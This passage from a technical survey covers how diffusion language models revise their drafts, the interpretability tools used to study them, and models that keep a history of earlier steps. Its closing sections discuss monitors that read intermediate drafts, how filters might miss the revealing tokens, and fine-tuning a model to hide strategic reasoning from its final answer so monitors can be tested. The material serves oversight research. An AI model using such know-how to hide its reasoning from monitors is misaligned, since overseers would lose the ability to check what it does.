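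The peak loss of 10.9 points is puzzlingly large. Lu re-masked at most about a fifth of the gaps, so more than half of those tokens must have gone from right to wrong. But Frković and colleagues found that LLaDA's instruction-trained version usually writes the same token again after re-masking. Part of the loss may therefore come from how the run refilled the gaps, for example if too few steps remained.

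The sensitive window also moved with the share of tokens masked at the start, peaking at step 10 with 30% masked and at the last step with 50%. Lu describes the findings as a pattern in one model and mainly one dataset, and explicitly doesn't claim a general law from three runs.

### A signal of progress

LLaDA and Dream receive no input indicating how far denoising has progressed. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that the models' hidden states still contain a signal of this progress. They defined progress as the share of answer positions already filled and trained small networks to predict it from the hidden state at a single position. In LLaDA-1.5, these predictions accounted for more than half of the variation in progress at every layer. Hidden states at filled positions worked nearly as well as those at masked positions.

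To change the signal, they averaged the hidden states of many runs at each of 100 levels of progress. During a new run, they replaced the average for the current level with the average for another:

$$\tilde h = h-\mu_t+\mu_{\hat t}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $\mu_t$ the average at the current level and $\mu_{\hat t}$ the average at the target level. If a canvas is 30% full, for example, shifting the signal towards 80% makes the model more confident, and shifting it towards 10% makes it less confident. Random changes of the same size had about half the effect on the predictions and pushed confidence in no consistent direction. Shifts near the output worked best. When the researchers shifted the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA, later layers mostly restored it.

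This intervention changes the internal signal without changing the canvas, so the same partial text can lead to different levels of confidence. In ordinary use, LLaDA's signal is the same whenever the canvas is the same, but the same words can appear with different numbers of masks. Forty finished tokens fill 63% of a 64-position canvas and only 16% of a 256-position one. If the signal works as Rulli and colleagues propose, the model would be less confident about the next word on the longer canvas, and a sampler that waits for confidence to reach a fixed threshold would write that word later. Low confidence in a log may therefore partly reflect how empty the canvas is.

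Confidence could also explain the result. It normally rises as the canvas fills, so late states differ from early ones in confidence as well as progress. The main LLaDA experiment added the difference between late and early states at layer 29 of 32, where it might raise confidence directly without affecting any internal clock. A better test would compare canvases that have different numbers of masks but produce equally confident predictions. Rulli and colleagues also didn't examine which tokens changed, so it is unclear whether shifting the signal back would ever bring back a discarded word.

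### Reading predictions layer by layer

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the logit lens at many layers and at every denoising step of LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller models, MDLM and SEDD. They counted how often the token read from each layer matched the final text. In MDLM, which has 12 layers, matches gradually became more frequent at later layers and later denoising steps.

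| MDLM layer | First step | Step 64 | Last of 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

Much of the rise over time comes from tokens already on the canvas, which the model only has to repeat. At positions still masked, the last layer's match rose from 3.6% to 53.1%.

In the larger models, readable predictions appear abruptly, around layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that LLaDA's early layers have little direct ability to predict tokens. Those layers still contain information, since a linear probe at LLaDA's first layer could distinguish positive from negative film reviews 86% of the time with half the words masked.

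A lens can also fail because it lacks an input that the output layer needs. MDLM's output layer adjusts to the noise level, which the model receives as an input. Without that adjustment, the lens matched at most about 8% of the final tokens.

Checking whether a lens's output matches the final text is a poor way to find overwritten tokens. In TraceDet's footballer question, a lens that decoded the correct but later overwritten answer "Distillery" from a middle layer would have been marked wrong.

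### When a topic or a tone takes shape

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah also trained sparse autoencoders on the four models to track properties broader than single words. They compared sports with business articles, positive with negative reviews, and formal with informal texts, and selected the features that differed most. Some are easy to name, such as an MDLM feature that was more active on sports articles and promotes the words "midfield", "winger" and "Trafford", but another sports feature promotes fragments such as "dyl" and "anooga".

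They then tracked these features while the models wrote. In MDLM, the topic features completed half their growth by step 22 of 1,024, and the sentiment features by step 232. In LLaDA's deepest tracked layer, about 72% of the growth in sentiment came in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter, which the researchers attribute to Dream having started as an autoregressive model.

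To check whether the timing matters, they steered the models by strengthening the chosen features during denoising. In MDLM, constant steering gave the target property an average classifier score of 89.5%. Steering mainly at the steps where the features normally grow gave 89.1% and damaged the text much less. Perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, was 86 with constant steering, 60 with timed steering and 46 without steering. The advantage of timed steering was less consistent in Dream.

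The best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. In MDLM, probes read sentiment most accurately at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow single positions in Dream as it worked on 800 GSM8K problems, one token per step. At each step, they listed the most active features at a position and measured the overlap with the list from the previous step. The overlap is the number of features the lists share divided by the number of different features across both, so two lists of four that share three have an overlap of 0.6. They did this under three different rules for choosing which position to fill next.

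| Rule | Accuracy | Features while masked | Features after the token is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | Change little | Change less |
| Largest gap between the top two candidates | 56% | Change early, then settle | Keep changing in deep layers |
| Lowest entropy | 59% | Change early, then settle | Keep changing in deep layers |

The last column describes how the model's representation of a token changes as the surrounding text fills in, even though the token stays the same at every later step. For example, the features at "bank" might change when "river" appears beside it. A log of canvases can't show this change.

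Wang, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that these changes are related to accuracy. Three rules are too few to establish this, and the random rule produced so many wrong solutions that its quiet features could result from poor text.

Replacing a hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes a model's predictions slightly worse, because the reconstruction is imperfect. In their check on the autoencoders, it sometimes made predictions better in Dream's early layers. The reconstruction evidently leaves out part of the original state, so the features don't fully describe it.

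### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Since DiffusionGemma derives from Gemma 4, tools built for Gemma 4 might also work on it. The follow-up researchers tested this in August 2026. They first compared the two models' hidden states for the same inputs and found that the similarity fell with depth, which gave some reason to doubt that the tools would transfer.

Probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 still mostly worked on DiffusionGemma. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 to recognize 56 concepts, such as clickbait, and most of the probes' accuracy carried over to DiffusionGemma without retraining. They also computed steering directions for 11 concepts, such as happiness, by taking the average state for texts with the concept and subtracting the average state for contrasting texts. They added each direction to DiffusionGemma's states in one run and subtracted it in another. A judge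 who didn't know which text was which could usually pick the one steered towards the concept, even when the direction came from Gemma 4.

The third tool was the *Jacobian lens*. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one, while the Jacobian lens first translates between them. For each layer $\ell$, researchers measure how small changes in a state $h$ affect the final layer, average this over many texts and collect the results in a matrix $J_\ell$. The readout is then

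$$W J_\ell h$$

where $W$ is the output layer. Lenses fitted to Gemma 4 also largely worked on DiffusionGemma. In one poem, the readout contained the rhyme a line in advance. DiffusionGemma's states also sometimes contained a concept at a position before the word that gave rise to it. This is possible because every canvas position can draw on later ones.

Engels and colleagues, by contrast, struggled to get the ordinary logit lens to work at DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers and did not establish why. The two results are compatible if those layers contain the information in a form that the output layer can't decode directly. The lens also works only in the late layers of LLaDA and Dream. Engels and colleagues suggest trying a *tuned lens*, which likewise learns a translation for each layer. Their successful eight-token cut avoided this problem because it used the model's final predictions.

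The probe tests used complete passages, so they show that DiffusionGemma represents finished text much as Gemma 4 does. But an early canvas consists mostly of random tokens, and tools fitted to normal text may work less well there.

### Copying states between runs

*Activation patching* tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, researchers run a model once on an input it answers correctly and once on an altered input that makes it fail. They then copy one state from the first run into the second. If the correct answer returns, the copied state carries information the model needs.

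*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this method to find where models process facts. The places that mattered most were the last token of the subject in the early-to-middle layers and the answer position in the upper layers. In "The Eiffel Tower is in [mask]", these would be "Tower" and the mask. The study doesn't break the effect down by denoising step.

To study a trajectory, researchers would have to copy a state at one step and follow its effects through later steps. Engels and colleagues list this as an open problem, and no one appears to have published such an experiment since. *TRACESTEER* (2026) comes close, because it uses representations of earlier predictions to adjust hidden states at later steps in LLaDA and Dream. In its case study, the ordinary and adjusted runs both began with wrong predictions, but only the adjusted run reached a correct answer.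 The method adds a connection between steps that LLaDA and Dream lack, so it can't show what they normally use.

Patching could help show whether DiffusionGemma uses the overwritten 3 in the "Gold" sequence. Researchers could copy in the hidden states at that position from a run in which the term is 16 instead of 13, without changing the canvas or the self-conditioning vectors. If the next term changed within the same pass, the model would be using a value held in its hidden states. Patching different layers would help show whether that value came from the input or from a new calculation.

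### Traces of an overwritten token

These tools are most useful for studying a token before it is overwritten. The distributions already record the token, but a lens could show which candidates came before it in earlier layers, and features could show that the model had begun to represent a topic before any word about it appeared.

What a token leaves behind depends on the model. In LLaDA, a discarded prediction such as the 25 leaves nothing in later hidden states beyond what the prompt and the canvas already contain. A token that was once on the canvas can leave indirect evidence in the words the model chose to fit it, as "Tokyo" fits "Japan". In DiffusionGemma, the self-conditioning vectors can also carry a trace of a token that never reached the canvas.

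To measure how long such traces last, researchers could train a probe on DiffusionGemma's states at step 8 to identify the top prediction at step 4, using only positions where the two steps' predictions differ. A second probe, given only the step-8 canvas, would show how well the step-4 prediction can be guessed from the surrounding words.

None of these studies ran that test. They mostly used probes and lenses to look for the original word, the final word or a property of the text. The feature timelines in *Steering Without Breaking* exclude many abandoned drafts, because the researchers kept only samples whose final text clearly had the property, which for topic meant 7% to 18% of them. A text that began about sport and ended about business would therefore be missing from the sports timeline. The timelines also count increases in a feature's activity but ignore decreases.

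## Keeping the history: models and monitors that see earlier steps

An ordinary masked sampler gives the model only the prompt and the current canvas, so an erased token can affect later steps only through the other tokens it influenced. Some researchers treat this as a defect and give the model a record of its earlier states. But erasing is also useful because it frees space for further work.

### Erased tokens as reusable space

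*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) derives how long a canvas a diffusion model needs for a given computation. It describes the computation as a circuit of $N$ simple logical operations arranged in $d$ layers, the widest of which has $w$ operations. The model computes one layer per step.

| Sampler | Positions needed | Example: 1,000 layers of 100 operations |
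|---|---|---|
| Never changes a committed token | $N$ | 100,000 |
| Can remask | $2w+2\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil$ | 220 |
| Can replace tokens directly | $w+\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil$ | 110 |

Without revision, every intermediate result stays on the canvas. With remasking, the model writes each new layer in one half of the canvas while the previous layer is still in the other half, and the sampler then masks the old layer. Direct replacement needs only one area because the new layer overwrites the old one. The logarithmic terms account for the space a step counter needs. All three samplers take about $d$ steps, so revision reduces the space needed but not the time.

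These are existence proofs. Jiang and colleagues build the model by hand from shallow circuits with a two-symbol vocabulary, and don't show that training would produce such a model.

*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result by comparing diffusion models with parallel processors that share a memory. The canvas has to grow with the total work if the model never erases tokens, but only with the memory the work requires if the model can erase them by remasking. With a canvas of polynomial length, a model that never erases can solve only problems in P (those solvable in polynomial time), while one that erases can solve everything in PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory). Doing so may take exponentially many steps, and a log of such a run would be exponentially longer than the finished text. *LED* (2026) also argues that rewriting increases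 what a masked model can compute.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 100 Sudoku puzzles to fill in cells, erase failed attempts and try again. The finished grids contain none of the failed attempts. The model solved 99.3% of the test puzzles, compared with 89.5% for a larger masked model that couldn't erase and was trained on 1.8 million puzzles.

### A position used as scratch space

Jiang and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a sampler must write a random string of bits with an even number of ones. The sampler takes two steps. It first writes a draft $y$ of random bits, except that the last bit is always 0. It then replaces the whole draft with $z$, where $z_1=y_1$ and every later $z_i$ is 1 if $y_i$ differs from $y_{i-1}$ and 0 if they match.

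| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, after step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final text, after step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final text has four ones. The number of ones is always even because each 1 marks a change in the draft. With an extra 0 added in front, the draft starts and ends at 0, so it must change an even number of times.

Each final bit depends on at most two draft bits, so the model can compute all of them at once. Jiang and colleagues proved that a model made of shallow circuits can't do this task in a fixed number of steps if it has no spare positions and never changes a committed token. The last bit it writes has to make the total even, so it depends on all the others, and circuits of this kind can't compute that for long strings. With twice as many positions, the same model could write the draft in one half and the answer in the other, but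 the draft would stay in the finished text.

In this example, a reader who knows the rule can recover the draft, because each draft bit is 1 exactly when the final text up to that point has an odd number of ones. Many other operations lose information. If a model replaces two bits with 0 because they weren't both 1, nobody can tell from the 0 what they were.

*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility result to models with limited revision. The task, which a quantum circuit of constant depth can do, is to write many blocks of bits, each with an even number of ones. The researchers proved that a diffusion model made of shallow circuits can't do this even approximately in a fixed number of steps if the total number of its spare positions and revisions grows more slowly than the number of blocks.

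Such a model could finish a block in two ways. It could write the last few bits together, but it would draw each one separately and so couldn't coordinate them, just as separate draws can produce "New Angeles". Or it could write the last bit alone, but that bit again depends on all the others. The two-step method avoids this problem by rewriting bits in every block, which exceeds the limit on revisions. Arunachalam and colleagues note that their bounds don't hold without the limits, so the result doesn't restrict diffusion models in general.

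DiffusionGemma's standard sampler couldn't write the random draft in one step. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 0.69, so with a budget of 0.1 the sampler would accept only one such bit per step.

Samplers that remask also seem to make little use of positions as scratch space. *TIPS* (2026) tracked a learned remasking policy and found that between 91% and 98% of remasked tokens came back unchanged, usually within one to three passes. A position used for scratch work would normally end up with a different token. *TIPS* suggests that hiding an unreliable token may help the model predict other tokens, even if the hidden one later returns. If so, a token's temporary absence can matter more than any change to it, and a log of only changed tokens would not record that absence.

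### Adding the past to the model's input

A model that sees only the current canvas can get stuck in a loop. Suppose it masks a wrong 7 in a Sudoku grid and then predicts 7 again. If nothing else has changed, the canvas is the same as before, and a sampler without randomness will repeat the two steps indefinitely.

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*. Their sampler masks a token whenever the model gives the mask symbol a higher probability than the token, and otherwise keeps the token. It fills every masked position with the model's top prediction. To prevent loops, they added *History Reference*, which works separately at each position.

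1. The program looks up the embedding of whatever is at the position now, whether a token or a mask.
2. It takes the running total from the previous step, multiplies it by a decay factor and rotates it by a fixed amount.
3. It adds the two together and gives the sum to the model in place of the ordinary embedding.

As a formula, this is

$$a^{(t)}=e^{(t)}+\gamma R\,a^{(t-1)}$$

where $e^{(t)}$ is the current embedding, $a^{(t)}$ the new total, $\gamma$ the decay factor and $R$ the rotation. A cell that held a 7 one step ago and is now masked contributes the mask's embedding plus a shrunken, rotated copy of the embedding for 7. The model can therefore distinguish it from a cell that held a 4. Each embedding rotates once more at every step, so its angle shows how old it is. Without the decay and the rotation, "4 then 7" and "7 then 4" would give the same total.

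History Reference has no parameters of its own, but the model has to learn to use it. The team trained models on synthetic histories, generated by a program that replaced parts of correct texts with masks and plausible wrong tokens.

They then tested a model with 0.81 million parameters on solved Sudoku boards in which they had changed between 4 and 20 digits.

| Version | Boards restored exactly | Masked mistakes that came back | Rule-breaking cells per board |
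|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 82.4% | 0.57% | 0.58 |
| Plain sum | 91.4% | 0.07% | 0.30 |
| With decay | 89.4% | 0.07% | 0.36 |
| With decay and rotation | 93.4% | 0.03% | 0.24 |

History clearly helps here, but preventing repeated mistakes probably explains only part of the gain. Boards have about 12 wrong cells on average, so if the model masks each wrong cell once, a repeat rate of 0.57% comes to about 7 repeats per 100 boards. That is fewer than the 11 additional boards per 100 that the full method restored. The history may also help the model identify which remaining digits are correct.

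On text, the team compared fine-tuning LLaDA with the whole method to ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.8% on MATH500 and from 30.6% to 39.4% on the programming benchmark MBPP. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the history from that of the new masking rule, so the evidence for History Reference itself comes from Sudoku.

One of their text examples shows a correction spreading from the reasoning to the answer. The problem was to write the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and find a + b.

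| Step | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −2 + 4 = 2 | 2 |
| 115 | [mask] + [mask] = 2 | 2 |
| 135 | −1 + 5 = [mask] | 2 |
| 138 | −1 + 5 = 4 | [mask] |
| 139 | −1 + 5 = 4 | 4 |

The first draft's numbers, −2 and 4, are the limits for x − 1 instead of x, so the original mistake was probably not adding 1. A reader can work this out from the log but not from the final text.

### Conditioning on the whole trajectory

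At every step, CaDDi takes in the whole trajectory so far, keeping earlier states separate instead of adding them up. In *Non-Markovian Discrete Diffusion with Causal Language Models*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) designed it this way because a model that sees only the current state can build on its own errors.

This required a change to the training data. Ordinary masked diffusion adds noise by masking more of the text, so a noisier version contains nothing that the cleaner one lacks, and a history of such versions would be redundant. CaDDi's training instead corrupts the original text independently at each noise level. If three versions each hide a random 80% of the tokens, about 49% are visible in at least one version, compared with 20% in any single version.

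To generate text, the model uses all the earlier states to predict a complete clean text. The program then masks a new random selection of tokens in that text, usually fewer than in the previous step, and adds the result to the trajectory. Since the masks fall in new places each time, any word can change. The model receives each token with two numbers, one for its position in the text and one for its step. Long trajectories don't fit into the model's input, so the paper also describes ways to shorten or combine them.

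With 64 steps, CaDDi needed at most 1.41 bits per character on text8, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, compared with at most 1.46 for the best of the other diffusion models (lower is better). On a collection of news sentences, CaDDi's output had a perplexity of 143 under GPT-2, better than the 182 of the best earlier diffusion model. Under Llama 2, however, two of the earlier models scored slightly better than CaDDi at the same setting.

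The team also inserted wrong predictions partway through generation. This degraded CaDDi's text less than that of D3PM and MDLM, two masked models that see only the current state. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history, because CaDDi can also rewrite any word, while those models normally keep whatever they have written. Researchers could isolate it by hiding the earlier states from a version of CaDDi that can still rewrite any word.

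### What a reader gains

Both teams designed their methods to improve the model's output, and neither makes a trajectory easier to follow. History Reference mixes several tokens into one vector, which a person can't read directly. But anyone who has saved the canvases and knows the decay and rotation can recompute the vector exactly, so it adds no information to the saved canvases. CaDDi's history consists of ordinary tokens and masks, so anyone can print it, but a person still has to work out which earlier token mattered.

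A saved trajectory also becomes more important with these models, because the current canvas is no longer enough to explain the next step. In LLaDA, two runs with the same canvas get the same predictions, however they arrived there. With History Reference or CaDDi, the predictions can differ because overwritten tokens can influence later steps directly.

However, both designs make it easier to test whether an overwritten token mattered. In CaDDi, a researcher could change one token in one earlier state without changing the current state. With History Reference, the researcher could subtract one old token's contribution from the sum. If the next prediction changes, the model was using that token.

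### What an outside record costs

A separate program can also log the history without changing the model. For one DiffusionGemma canvas, the log's size depends mostly on whether it includes the model's *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The estimates below use 18 bits per token and 16 bits for every other number.

| What the log keeps | Per step | 12 steps | 48 steps |
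|---|---|---|---|
| One token per position | 576 bytes | 7 kB | 28 kB |
| Top eight tokens with probabilities | 8.7 kB | 104 kB | 418 kB |
| Final-layer hidden states | 1.4 MB | 17 MB | 69 MB |
| All logits | 134 MB | 1.6 GB | 6.4 GB |

The figure in the first row covers either the canvas or the top predictions, and keeping both doubles it. A canvas usually takes about 12 steps, and code tends to take fewer than ordinary prose, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

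The model's output layer computes all 262,144 logits at a position from one hidden state of 2,816 numbers. Someone who has the model can save the hidden states instead of the logits, which takes about 1% of the storage, and recompute the logits later with small rounding differences. Saving only the random seed would take even less space, but replaying the run exactly is difficult.

Reading the earlier canvases takes more resources than storing them. A monitor that received every canvas would read up to 48 times as much text, or 12 to 16 times as much at the usual number of steps. At that usual number, it would read 3,072 to 4,096 tokens for a 256-token answer, and about 77,000 to 103,000 for DiffusionGemma's average AIME 2026 answer of 6,445 tokens. Engels and colleagues list this extra reading among the limitations of their approach and say they haven't run such monitors in practice.

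### Giving monitors the drafts

Engels and colleagues propose giving a monitor only the top intermediate tokens, perhaps without duplicates or tokens similar to the final text, so that it has less to read. They suggest that this might make diffusion models easier to monitor than comparable autoregressive models, which don't produce intermediate drafts.

However, the filter could remove the tokens that matter. In the squares problem, a filter based on similarity might discard the overwritten 9, because its embedding is probably close to that of the final answer, 8. It could also discard the 3 that became "Gold" if another 3 appears nearby. A list of changes at each position, such as "12, 9, 8", would be short and keep these tokens. But it would grow much longer whenever the text shifts by one position, since every later position would change too.

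More text may also make a monitor worse. If the drafts raised the share of cases it catches from 80% to 90% but also raised its false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, its g-mean² score would fall from 0.72 to 0.63. Mixed drafts like "New Angeles" could cause such false alarms.

No one appears to have published a trial of this proposal. The detectors in TraceDet and similar studies use intermediate steps, but their input is mostly entropies rather than words, and they flag false answers rather than misbehaviour. A trial could give one monitor only the final text, a second the final text and the drafts that led to it, and a third the final text and drafts from an unrelated run. The third monitor would show whether a longer input by itself changes the score.

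The trial would also need cases where the drafts contain something the final text hides. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model to reason strategically during denoising and to leave that reasoning out of its answer. Researchers would then know what the monitor should find, though a model trained to hide its reasoning may do so differently from one that learned to hide it on its own.

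### Describing trajectories automatically

Engels and colleagues also propose a program that writes a short description of how the model produced a canvas, possibly after comparing many runs. For the squares problem, it should report that the model first finds the squares and then counts them. A person could understand that in seconds instead of reading thousands of tokens.

Such a description can give the correct order of events and still be wrong about their causes, which are uncertain even in the squares problem. A language model that writes the description from the log may add a causal link because it makes a better story.

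Researchers could check a description by using it to predict the result of an experiment. If the model counts the squares it has listed, its answer should change from 8 to 7 when researchers remove one of them from the canvas and the self-conditioning vectors partway through and prevent the model from restoring it. Repeating this with different seeds would show whether the description fits the model's usual method or only one run.
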